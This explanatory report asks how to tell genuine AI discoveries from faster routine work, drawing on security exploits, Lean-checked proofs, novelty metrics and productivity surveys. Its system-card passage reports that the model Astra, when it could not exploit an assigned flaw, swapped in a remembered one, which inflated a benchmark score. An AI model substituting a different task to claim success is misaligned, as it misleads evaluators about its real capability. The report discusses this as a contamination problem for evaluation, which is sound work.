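# How to Tell Whether AI Is Making New Discoveries or Only Speeding Up Known Work

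## What the question means and how a signal can answer it

Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, now also work as agents. A program lets them run code, see what happened and try again, for hours if needed. These agents find software flaws, prove theorems and propose experiments in large numbers. They may be producing new ideas, or they may be applying existing ideas faster and more cheaply than people can, in places nobody had found the time to look. Thousands of new results would fit either explanation. A large team of junior analysts following a standard manual would also find thousands of unknown flaws, without inventing a new way to break software.

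New discoveries are especially hard to tell from faster known work in software security, because so much of the human work there was already repetitive. Most flaws that people find in a year are variants of known patterns, and wholly new classes are uncommon, the security researcher Chris Rohlf writes in an article for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Rohlf thinks this favours language models, because repeating what was in their training data, which critics complain is mostly what they do, is roughly the right skill for finding variants of known flaws. The rarity of new classes also means that the total number of flaws found would look much the same even if a system invented new classes of attack as often as the best human researchers do, because familiar ones would far outnumber them.

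### Basic terms

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program's design or code that lets someone break its security. An exploit is code, or a series of steps, that uses the flaw. If the program's maintainers don't yet know about the flaw, it is called a zero-day because they have had zero days to fix it.

Flaws that become public usually get a number in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, such as CVE-2024-0517. The catalogue added about 40,000 entries in 2024, according to an official at CISA, the US agency that sponsors it, quoted in CyberScoop (2025). A second catalogue, CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), lists types of flaw. Its entry 416, "use after free", covers every case in which a program keeps using memory it has already given back, and many CVE numbers fall under it. A new CVE number therefore marks a new flaw, but the flaw may be of a known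 type. A new CWE type would be better evidence of a new idea, though the editors also add types to split or tidy up old ones.

A benchmark is a set of test problems for comparing AI systems. Most are known-answer benchmarks, whose problems are fixed and already have solutions. Some take their problems from capture-the-flag competitions, or CTFs, in which players break into prepared systems to recover a hidden string. Cybench is one of these, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes its tasks as professional-level. A benchmark saturates when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between models. The practical maximum can be below 100% because some problems are faulty. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, Epoch AI cites a likely error rate of 5 to 10% and puts saturation at around 90%.

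High scores can also come from memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model Astra scored 100% on a test of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In one task, though, Astra was given the description and repair of a published flaw, failed to write a working exploit for it, and instead exploited a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI suspected that such recall had inflated the score, so it built a second set from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. While working on that set, Astra also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported, which is better evidence of discovery than the perfect score.

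Mathematics has a cleaner check on truth. Lean is a language for writing proofs in which a computer checks every step, and Mathlib is its main library of proved results. A proof that passes is correct, but the check doesn't show whether the idea in it is new.

### Four rungs, from speed-up to new kind

People use "discovery" both for finding an unknown bug of a familiar type and for inventing a new branch of mathematics. A four-level scale distinguishes between them.

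| Rung | Meaning | Example from security | Example from mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up | Doing work of a known kind faster, more cheaply or in greater volume, with known techniques | Writing an exploit for a published flaw in an hour instead of a week | Rewriting an accepted proof in Lean in a day instead of a year |
| New instance | A result nobody had before, from a known technique | An unknown use-after-free flaw in a browser | A record prime number that passes the Lucas–Lehmer test, which dates from 1930 |
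| New combination | Known techniques in a union or application nobody had tried | An attack that joins minor flaws in two programs nobody had thought to connect | Hendrik Lenstra's factoring method of 1987, which carried an older method over to elliptic curves |
| New kind | A technique, class of flaw, mathematical object or concept with no known precedent | Paul Kocher's demonstration in 1996 that the time a computer takes over a calculation can give away its secret key | Paul Cohen's invention of forcing in 1963, to show that the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove the continuum hypothesis |

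The ladder ranks only novelty. A new instance of a known kind of flaw in a hospital's network software may do far more damage than a new kind of attack that works in one laboratory, and many hard theorems can be proved through skillful use of known techniques.

A speed-up or a new instance needs no new idea, but a new kind does. Most disputes will be about new combinations, because nearly all work joins things that existed before. A sceptic can therefore describe almost anything as recombination, and an enthusiast can describe a routine pairing of two tools as a breakthrough. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed theories and measures of novelty to try to settle where to draw the line. For the arithmetic below, "making discoveries" means that AI systems produce at least some results on the upper two rungs, and "only faster" means that everything they produce is on the lower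 two.

"No known precedent" is also a claim about earlier work, so someone has to do a prior-art audit, a search to establish that neither the result nor the idea behind it already existed. If a forgotten paper turns up years later, it can move the result down the ladder.

### How far a signal should move a belief

Since high counts and high scores turn up under both accounts, it is little use to ask whether a signal is impressive, or even whether it is what one would expect if AI were making discoveries. One has to ask how much likelier the signal is if AI is making discoveries than if it is only faster. The answer is a number, the likelihood ratio, and the rule for using it is short:

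odds after = odds before × (chance of the signal if AI is making discoveries ÷ chance of the signal if AI is only faster)

Suppose somebody is 20% confident that AI is making discoveries, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic. A high count of new flaws is very likely if AI is making discoveries, say 0.9, and nearly as likely if AI is only faster, say 0.8. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.125, which raises the odds to 0.28 and the confidence to 22%. A new class of attack, confirmed by independent experts, might well not have turned up yet even if AI is making discoveries, so its probability might be 0.3. If AI is only faster, it should hardly ever turn up, say 0.02. The ratio is 15, which raises the original odds to 3.75 and the confidence to 79%.

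| Signal (invented numbers) | Chance if making discoveries | Chance if only faster | Ratio | 20% becomes, if the signal appears | 20% becomes, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High count of flaws | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 22% | 11% |
| Expert-confirmed new class of attack | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 79% | 15% |

The last column shows how much a negative result would count against the hypothesis. A low count would have been weak evidence against it, since a system that cannot find many familiar flaws is a poor candidate for finding unfamiliar ones. The absence of a confirmed new class lowers the hypothesis's probability by only five points, because new classes are rare anyway. Sceptics are right to treat the lack of an AI discovery like Kocher's or Cohen's as evidence, but on numbers like these it is weak evidence.

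The second signal is strong almost entirely because the 0.02 is so low. This is the probability that experts would confirm a new class of attack even though AI had no new idea. That could happen, for example, if they missed a precedent, or if a human researcher had the idea and the AI system only carried it out. If the probability were 0.1, the ratio would fall to 3, and the signal would raise a starting probability of 20% to 43% instead of 79%. A prior-art audit is worthwhile because it lowers the probability of a false confirmation.

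Weak signals add up to much less when they are not independent. Ten independent signals, each with a ratio of 1.125, would together raise a probability of 20% to about 45%. But high counts from ten software projects are not independent. If cheap, fast searching explains the first count, it also explains the other nine, so they add almost no evidence.

### Whether the signal comes in time

A signal can separate the two accounts perfectly and still arrive too late for anyone to act on it. Economists call an indicator leading if it changes before the thing it should warn of, coincident if it changes at the same time, and lagging if it changes afterwards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it must do when a model has them, uses the same terms. Its top threshold for AI that improves itself has two versions. The leading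 indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging one is an improvement of a whole model generation in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, kept up for several months, so the acceleration would be months old before anyone could confirm it.

In security, counts and scores come out at once but settle little. An expert reading of an attack settles a good deal, but the details usually have to wait until the maintainers have fixed the flaw. When Astra broke into a browser and an operating system in laboratory tests, OpenAI withheld the product names and how the exploits worked, to avoid endangering systems without the fix. That was sensible, but an outsider would need that information to place the exploits on the ladder.

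How early a report must come depends on who has to decide. A report that comes too late for a company choosing whether to train a model further may still reach a hospital's software team months before it has to decide.

### Why the difference matters for policy

If AI is only making known attacks faster, defenders broadly know what to do but have to do it sooner. They need to find flaws before attackers do, repair them quickly, and pay for neglected maintenance. OpenAI mostly proposes measures like these in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, where it argues that AI changes the "speed, scale, and economics" of security and that defenders have an advantage that may be brief. New kinds of attack would require other measures too, because scanners built around known patterns would miss them and defenders cannot quickly repair a class of flaw that nobody has described. Such attacks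 would strengthen the case for restricting access to the strongest models and for funding research into new defences.

OpenAI uses a version of this distinction in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the High threshold when its capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". It reaches Critical when there is a real chance that they open up a "qualitatively new threat vector", a route to severe harm unlike any seen before. The split is fairly clean in biology, where High means helping a novice create a known threat, and Critical means helping an expert develop a novel one or completing the whole engineering work without people. The 2023 version of the framework, as quoted by Epoch AI, put help for novices and novel threats at the same level, so the line between them dates from version 2, of 15 April 2025.

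That version was still in force when OpenAI rated Astra in September 2026. OpenAI had announced in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would "evolve" the framework, but its *Safety* news page listed no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold. If a model reaches Critical, the company must also have safeguards during development, and must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate ones. Once OpenAI judged that Astra might be Critical, it extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools. It estimates that this kind of monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for whatever it covers. OpenAI (2026) also applies parts of the framework in a public document on how its practices meet legal requirements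 in California and the European Union.

The line between known and novel is much less clear in cybersecurity. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale. It reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find zero-days of all severity levels and write working exploits for them, in many hardened real-world systems, without human help. The second is that it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" when given only a goal. Novel strategies would be at least new combinations. Zero-days are new instances, and a model could find any number of them with known techniques alone, even in hardened systems. A large enough speed-up also counts as "net new", one of the conditions for tracking a danger, because the term covers harm that was previously out of reach "at that scale" or "for that cost".

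Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical, and the published evidence relates to the zero-day condition. Security experts watched the tests but could not suggest ideas. Astra found several unknown flaws in a browser and, after 29 hours, had a working chain of exploits against a build that lacked some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the chain to the official release. Astra compromised the operating system within 12 hours. It did much more than Rohlf expected in the article for CSET, which judged the models of its day unable to write such intricate exploits in one go. But Rohlf also pointed out that people assemble exploits from reusable parts. A chain of new flaws in a familiar arrangement may therefore be only a set of new instances. In separate tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware,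 compared with 34 for its predecessor, but had no success against fully hardened targets.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says the model can find unknown flaws and "develop ways to exploit them". The system card of 3 September says it can "develop new ways to exploit them". Every exploit for an unknown flaw is new in the sense that nobody had written it before, and the published evidence supports the word "new" only in that sense. A model that applied known techniques very well and without help would have earned the same rating, so the likelihood ratio of a Critical rating in cybersecurity is not far above 1.

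## What counts as a new idea, and attempts to measure it

Most disputes about novelty concern new combinations of known ideas. Philosophers and patent lawyers developed tests for such cases long before language models existed, and in 2026 several researchers wrote software that tries to score the novelty of a proof.

### Boden's three types of creativity

In one of the best-known schemes, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2004, *Creativity in a Nutshell*) defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable. "New" can mean new to the person who has the idea or new in history. A pupil who works out unaided that there are infinitely many prime numbers has an idea that is new to the pupil but not new in history, because Euclid had it first.

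Whether AI makes discoveries depends on whether its ideas are new in the historical sense. The personal sense is still worth checking, because a system that reaches an old result by itself, rather than repeating it from its training data, has an ability it could use on an open problem. Outsiders can seldom tell which happened. *The Refutability Gap* (2026) counts this among the main obstacles to testing AI reasoning, because nobody outside the companies can search the training data for an earlier version of the idea.

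Boden distinguishes three types of creativity, each surprising in a different way. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists compared the atom to a solar system, which surprises people because it is unlikely. Exploratory creativity stays inside an accepted style of thinking, such as a school of painting or a theory of molecules, and finds something its rules already allowed. Boden compares it to leaving the motorway for a small road that was always on the map. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, gives the example of Friedrich von Kekulé, who proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a closed ring, at a time when chemists thought of such molecules as open strings.

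On the ladder, exploration mostly produces new instances, combination produces new combinations, and transformation produces new kinds. Boden doesn't dismiss exploration, which is what Crick and Watson did most of the time. She admits that no clear line separates exploration from transformation. Any rule change, however small, allows something that was impossible before, so someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental.

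In 2009 Boden thought that combination would be the hardest type of creativity for computers. A program could pair ideas "until kingdom come", but it lacked the broad knowledge of the world that people use to throw out the pointless pairs. Language models have since learned much of that knowledge from text, and critics now say that AI is good at combination but incapable of transformation.

### Non-obviousness in patent law

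Patent offices must decide case by case what counts as a new idea. An invention must be new, meaning nobody has disclosed it before, and it must not be "obvious to a person skilled in the art", a phrase Boden quotes. By that standard, a previously unknown software flaw of a familiar type is new but usually obvious, because a competent researcher would expect to find such flaws by looking.

Patent law's obviousness test is most useful for combinations. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that combining familiar elements by known methods is probably obvious if it yields only predictable results. For an AI result, one would ask whether a specialist who knew everything published at the time would have expected the combination to work. An invention can pass this test without being a new kind of thing. Computer-generated designs began passing it long ago. Boden reports that an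 AI program from the early 1980s designed a three-dimensional silicon chip that won a patent.

Whether a result counts as obvious depends heavily on which tools the imagined specialist may use. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes that anyone judging a paper as a human contribution should subtract every part that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did that part by hand. This amounts to a test of non-obviousness with AI in the role of the skilled person. The test suits Guo's purpose of crediting people for what only they contributed. But it can't show whether AI makes discoveries, because a specialist with access to the system under test could reproduce its results and would have to call them all obvious. For that question, the specialist should have only tools that predate the system.

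### The dispute over recombination

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models lack abduction, one of three forms of reasoning distinguished by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a rule to a case and reaches a conclusion that must follow. Induction generalises a rule from many cases. Abduction starts from something surprising and guesses a cause, or a new rule, that would explain it. Zahavy grants that language models have mastered induction and are fast mastering deduction, but calls them "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump to new axioms.

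Zahavy's evidence is Einstein's general theory of relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, physicists had almost no observational reason to replace Newton's theory of gravity. They knew of one anomaly, a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, and blamed it on an undiscovered planet. A system trained to reduce its errors would have had very few to reduce. Einstein instead imagined that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. Zahavy thinks a current model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions, but could not have arrived at those assumptions because it has no physical experience to imagine with. He proposes giving AI systems a simulated world in which they can intervene, for instance by cutting the cable of a lift.

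One case can show that imagined sensation can lead to new axioms, but not that nothing else can. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point to Max Planck, who in 1900 solved a puzzle about the radiation of hot bodies with the formula E = hν, under which energy comes in fixed packets. He needed no imagined sensation to do it. Balani and Panda suspect that models lack a deeper physical mechanism that gives errors serious enough consequences to force a change of mind. Neither account helps much in judging a particular result, because someone who has only a finished proof or exploit can't observe physical imagination or the consequences of an error.

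*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tests the narrower suspicion that models fall back on the most familiar answer. The researchers gave fourteen models abstract problems that have a usual answer, then added constraints that ruled it out. On the main version of the task, three of the models gave the usual answer in 106 of 108 calls without the constraints, and a correct different answer in 159 of 162 calls with them. These three models can evidently drop the usual answer when the problem rules it out, but the researchers supplied the constraints, whereas Einstein had to find his own.

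*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) makes the most detailed argument about mathematics. Gangloff, who works at the University of Ostrava, takes up Zahavy's question but doubts that there is a single jump. Gangloff observes that when AI systems choose what to search for, as Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve do, their best-known results are nearly all objects of a type the problem had already named, such as a larger set with a given property. Gangloff infers that current systems recombine and search a learned stock of moves, and that someone has to specify the type of thing they look for. If so, more computing power would let them search that type more thoroughly but never add a new one, and some mathematics would stay out of reach however long they searched.

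Gangloff works this out for several ways in which mathematicians have come by new ideas.

| Where the idea comes from | What search over a fixed type can do | What needs a new type |
|---|---|---|
| A stubborn problem | Find a counterexample or a record-breaking construction | Galois's groups, which explained why radicals solve some fifth-degree equations and not others |
| Two distant fields | Notice that quantities known in both fields vary together | Build the theory that explains the link |
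| A goal | Work back from the goal to a missing lemma | Gerhard Frey's curve, made from an imagined counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem |
| An existing human practice | Score a proposed formal version by the theorems that follow from it | Alan Turing's decision to treat a clerk following rules as a mathematical object |

Gangloff is more hopeful that AI could produce the kind of ideas that mathematicians import from the sciences. Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai, for example, turned entropy from physics into a tool for classifying abstract systems. An AI system with a good enough simulated world might do something similar.

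Gangloff also says the claim would be refuted if scaled search alone produced a new basic concept, or if a system proposed a new category of object, "not just a new member of an old one", that later proved valuable. In August 2026 Gangloff knew of no such case and called the claim "a bet that could lose".

The main reply is that recombination only lacks scale, and that systems might reach what now looks closed to them with more computing power, better search programs or more training of the kind that DeepMind gave its theorem prover AlphaProof. Gangloff answers that inventing a type differs in kind from searching one. But what counts as a type depends on how one describes the search. A system that writes Lean can define a group in a few lines, so the definition of a group already belongs to a fixed type, "definitions that one can write in Lean." Strictly speaking, a definition doesn't make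 any new theorem provable, since one could always replace the new word with what it stands for, but it does make proofs shorter and easier to find. On this description, Galois searched an enormous space extremely well, and a better search program could in principle do the same.

Boden reports a general version of this objection, that transformation is only exploration one level up. She replies that exploration leaves all the starting rules alone while transformation alters some of them, but somebody still has to judge how fundamental the change is. Gangloff concedes that every new definition consists of existing pieces, but offers the rule of thumb that a new concept is typically short and opens up further results, while a counterexample is typically long and specific to its problem. The rule is sensible, but it works only in hindsight, so a refutation of Gangloff's claim could take years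 to recognise. The claim that AI can't produce new kinds of idea even in principle is therefore weak. The observation behind it, that AI had mostly found new members of known types, is much stronger, at least up to August 2026.

Other commentators that month saw a similar pattern. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorts AI's mathematical advances into counterexamples and novel applications of known techniques that experts either did not know or had not thought of using. The mathematician Timothy Gowers emphasised the contrast between counterexamples and proofs, but added that models "can find proofs of difficult statements as well", according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. Applying a known technique where no expert had thought to use it is a new combination, which belongs on the third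 rung. So even the sceptical classification credits AI with some discoveries, and the remaining disagreement is about the top rung. Specialists would have to read each proof to settle whether it belongs there.

### PriorProof: how unusual are the ingredients?

Few specialists are available to assess the many AI-generated proofs, so an automatic novelty score would be valuable even if they used it only to decide which proofs to read first. Lean makes such a score possible because a computer can list every earlier result that a checked proof relies on, and Mathlib's public history shows what the library contained on any date.

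Somani (2026), in *PriorProof*, uses both facts to measure how unusual a proof's ingredients are for a theorem of its sort. The program lists the results that the proof uses and drops routine ones. Where the proof relies on a recent helper result, the program replaces it with the older results underneath, so that a proof can't score highly just because its author gave things new names. It then groups the results into families. To find out what was normal, it takes the 32 theorems in an earlier copy of Mathlib whose statements most resemble the new one, and counts which families their proofs used. Those counts, with a small contribution from the rest of the library, give each family an expected probability. The score is

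Sₜ(D) = Σᵢ wᵢ × [−log qₜ(fᵢ | D)]

Here D is the theorem, fᵢ is a family that its proof uses, and wᵢ is that family's weight. The term qₜ(fᵢ | D) is the probability of that family for such a theorem, estimated from Mathlib as it stood at the start of the quarter in which the proof appeared. The negative logarithm of a probability, called surprisal, is near zero for an expected event and large for a rare one.

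Suppose a proof about compact spaces has three dependencies. The weights and probabilities are invented, and the logarithms are natural ones.

| Family | Weight | Expected probability | Surprisal | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.32 |
| Distances | 0.3 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| Convergence of sequences | 0.5 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Total | | | | 2.51 |

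Suppose a second proof of the same theorem uses measure theory, the mathematics of sizes and probabilities, instead of sequences. Neither the 32 similar theorems nor anything else in that part of the library used it, so the estimate depends only on how often the library as a whole uses it. Somani's settings for topology give that frequency a weight of 3%. If measure theory makes up 3.3% of everything used in Mathlib, its expected probability here is 0.03 × 0.033, or about 0.001. Its surprisal is 6.91, its contribution at the same weight is 3.45, and the total rises to 4.47. PriorProof would therefore rate the second proof as less standard, and a reader could see that measure theory was the reason.

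Somani tested the scores against the judgement of topologists, who saw 76 pairs of proofs without the scores and said which proof in each pair took the less standard route. Twelve of the pairs were "canonical", clear contrasts that Somani had picked by hand. Four topologists took part, but Somani excluded one who had spent about seven seconds on each comparison. Somani made that decision after a first look at the results, which is a weakness. PriorProof's scores matched the majority judgement of the other three on 53 of the 76 pairs (70%), including 11 of the 12 canonical ones. They matched on 42 of the 64 ordinary pairs (66%), where chance would give about half.

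PriorProof agreed with the majority of the three topologists on 53 pairs and disagreed on 23. If the majority is right, a higher score multiplies the odds that a proof is the less usual of the two by about 2.3. Among the 19 pairs with the largest differences in score, PriorProof agreed on 16, which gives a factor of about 5, though from very few cases. The majority is an uncertain standard, since the topologists were unanimous on only 49 pairs. OpenAI's small model gpt-5-mini agreed with the majority on 60 of the same pairs. The difference from PriorProof could be chance, but the formula has no proven advantage in accuracy over asking a language model. The formula does give the same answer every time, whereas gpt-5-mini changed its choice in 17 of 100 comparisons when Somani ran it again.

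PriorProof measures rarity, which is different from importance and even from originality. Somani warns that an awkward detour or a gap in the library can raise the score as much as an invention can, and that anyone could inflate it by adding rare but irrelevant machinery. In the example above, an unnecessary use of measure theory would have raised the score as much as an inspired one.

The score also misses much of what matters on the upper two rungs. In Boden's terms, PriorProof captures the surprise of a 100-to-1 horse winning, but not the surprise of something that seemed impossible. It scores each family separately, so an unexpected connection between two families that are both common in the area adds nothing. It also doesn't count new definitions. If somebody had formalised Galois's work in a library without groups, the program would have replaced the new concept with the older results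 it was built on.

Somani published scores for 248 topology theorems that entered Mathlib in the first half of 2024, but published none for the famous proofs of 2026. Somani writes that the program needs a better way to detect detours before anyone runs it on those proofs, because machine-generated proofs may take more detours than the carefully edited ones in Mathlib.

### Proof Perplexity: can a machine rebuild the steps?

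Das and Banerjee (2026), in *Proof Perplexity*, did score a famous 2026 proof. Their starting point resembles Guo's subtraction. If a step follows routinely from known results, an automatic prover should be able to restore it after someone removes it.

Each step gets two scores between roughly 0 and 1. One, for rebuilding, is 1 minus the length of the rebuilt proof divided by the size of the original, so a step that a prover can rebuild briefly scores near 1. If the prover fails within its budget of 50 moves, the step gets the minimum, 1/501, which corresponds to a blind guess among 500 candidate results and one null option. The other score, for typicality, compares the step's size and the results it cites with those found in each area of Mathlib, and is low if the step fits none of them. Das and Banerjee keep the lower of the two and take its negative logarithm as the step's surprisal, which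 can reach 6.22. They then average over the whole proof, giving larger steps more weight, and undo the logarithm:

proof perplexity = exp(Σᵢ wᵢ × surprisalᵢ ÷ Σᵢ wᵢ)

The result ranges from 1, when every step of the proof is easy to recover, to 501, when every step is as surprising as a blind guess.

Das and Banerjee applied this to Claude's 2026 proof that at least two-thirds of the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a particular line. (The Riemann hypothesis is that all of them do.) Anthropic had published a version in Lean, with 2,399 definitions and results. The proof scored 388 out of 501, and steps that they class as highly surprising made up 96% of it by weight. The scores of individual steps are evidence against new ideas, even though these overall figures look like strong evidence for them.

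| Step | Size | Length when rebuilt | Rebuilding score | Typicality score | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank–trace inequality | 150 | 13 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 3.04 |
| Von Neumann's trace inequality, from 1937 | 85 | No shorter | 0.002 | 0.45 | 6.22 |
| A large estimate concerning primes | 3,077,374,112 | No shorter | 0.002 | 0.99 | 6.22 |

Anthropic's own report identifies the rank–trace inequality as the new analytic ingredient of the proof. The inequality scores as highly surprising, which Das and Banerjee take as independent confirmation, but it scores far lower than an inequality that John von Neumann published in 1937. Nobody had added von Neumann's result to Mathlib, so the prover had nothing to rebuild it from, and it received the highest possible surprisal. Because the score measures surprise relative to Mathlib rather than the published literature, a proof that only applied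 published but unformalised mathematics could also score near the maximum.

The total hardly depends on the new ingredient, the rank–trace inequality, because the formula weights each ingredient by size and the estimate about primes is some twenty million times as large. (Elsewhere the paper gives the largest size as 68,703, which contradicts its own table, but the inequality would be a tiny part of the total with that figure too.) The formula also gives the minimum rebuilding score both to a step that the prover can't rebuild and to one that it rebuilds at the same length, so a short routine step can look like an invention.

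No prover actually attempted the steps. Das and Banerjee could not rerun Claude's search for the proof with a step removed, so they calculated the rebuilt lengths from the finished Lean text, and they don't claim that a real prover would have produced the same numbers. They also report no score for a human proof, so we can't tell whether 388 is high for a research proof or normal for any long argument in an area that Mathlib covers thinly. They advise readers to treat the 96% as the share that is hard to recover from Mathlib, "not as a count of new mathematical ideas". On that reading, the score would be high whether Claude had new ideas or skilfully used old ones from the literature, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A better experiment would score human and machine proofs of the same theorem side by side, as Somani suggests.

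### Checking whether a theorem is already known

Before asking how original a proof is, one can ask whether the theorem was already known. Searching Mathlib for the theorem is a simple but unreliable test. Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, describes two kinds of theorem that this test would wrongly count as new: trivial ones that nobody had bothered to record, and results that mathematicians have published but not formalised. Both errors inflate the number of apparent discoveries.

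Porto's program, AViD Journal, tries to correct for both. A language model translates each theorem in a paper into Lean. The program then runs six standard automatic tactics for between 10 and 30 seconds each, and labels the theorem trivial if any of them proves it. Otherwise it searches Mathlib, and then two indexes that together hold about 17 million statements from preprints, journals and textbooks, with journal coverage back to 1826. It discards anything later than the paper, and a language model judges whether any remaining match states the same theorem.

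When Mathlib already contains the theorem, the program can still ask whether the proof is new. It compares the sets of results that the two proofs cite:

distance = 1 − (results cited by both ÷ results cited by either)

Two different proofs that the square root of 2 is irrational shared 5 of 18 results, which gives a distance of 0.72. Porto counts anything above 0.5 as a different proof. But when Porto tried Euclid's and Euler's proofs that there are infinitely many primes, both formal versions became a call to the same Mathlib theorem, which removed most of the difference between the two ideas. The same could happen with any measure that uses the Lean version of a proof, including PriorProof and Proof Perplexity.

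The filter for trivial theorems worked well on a small test. It gave the expected answer for 22 of 24 theorems, and the other two had no agreed answer. The search for published results did much worse. Porto tested it on five papers that their authors had withdrawn because the result was already known, and five comparable papers that had not been withdrawn. The language model produced Lean code that compiled for seven of the ten, four of them withdrawn papers. When Porto checked the code by hand, it matched the original theorem for all four withdrawn papers but for none of the other three. In an earlier attempt, the model had defined a "congruent number", a concept from number theory, as "True", which compiled but was meaningless.

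For the four withdrawn papers with faithful translations, AViD Journal found none of the earlier results. Porto also looked up, by name, all twelve earlier works that researchers had identified as containing the theorems in their withdrawn papers. Neither index had any of them. Most dated from before 1991, and one was a result of Hardy and Littlewood from about 1928. A program that relied on these indexes would have called all twelve theorems new, as it would a real discovery, so it would be almost useless for detecting rediscoveries of old mathematics. A match is useful evidence that a theorem is old, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it is new, so a prior-art audit still needs people who know the older literature.

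Porto expects the indexes to do better when possible duplicates are recent and public, as when several groups use AI on the same problem. Porto's example is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with a language model's help, that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in July 2026. Porto cites it as a reason to build such a tool but did not run the program on it. Related counterexamples in higher dimensions were circulating within days, but for preprints the program's date filter can distinguish only between months.

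## Surveys and output data on faster routine work

Novelty scores and prior-art audits cover one result at a time, but economists and software researchers measure the flow of work. They ask scientists how much time AI saves them, or follow code from the first line to the finished product. In their data, speed-up appears as large gains in the steps that AI does and much smaller gains at the end of the process, where people still have to test and check.

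### Scientists' time and their untested ideas

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Nearly half used some form of AI every day. They reported saving just under seven hours a week on average and put most of that time back into research.

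The seven-hour average probably overstates how much time AI saves a typical scientist. It covers only those who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). The scientists also came from online panels, where frequent AI users may be over-represented, as Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. And a few heavy users can raise an average. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in *AI and Time at Work*, and the 9% of workers who said AI saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

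It is also unclear what counts as time saved. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) contrasts a "stopwatch view", on which time saved is whatever a clock records, with a "ledger view", which compares the whole job with and without the tool, up to the point where somebody uses the result. On the ledger view, no time is saved if a tool cuts an hour from writing but a colleague then spends an extra hour finding the mistakes. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking AI output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Those figures cover only the scientists' own checking, so they may miss time that other people spend later.

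About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. A backlog can grow simply because AI increases the number of hypotheses more than the number of tests. Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month and tests eight, then with AI thinks of twenty and tests ten. Its backlog used to grow by two a month and now grows by ten, even though it tests more than before. This would happen whether the extra hypotheses were original or slight variations on the old ones, so the likelihood ratio of a growing backlog is close to 1. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the researchers "don't specifically look at the quality of these hypotheses", though he suspects that many are worth considering.

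Other answers in the survey are more relevant to novelty, but some suggest that AI increases it and others that AI reduces it. Most of the scientists said AI gave them more insights from other disciplines and a broader research agenda, which might lead to new combinations of ideas. About half also said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. Both could be true of a scientist who reads more widely with AI's help and then picks the project that AI makes easiest.

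### From lines of code to software that people use

Software development leaves a record at every stage, so researchers don't have to rely on what people remember. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. Non-adopters from the same year would have been a less reliable comparison group, because many may have been using AI privately.

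The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to accept changes into the shared code, and a release is a version published for users.

| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
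|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

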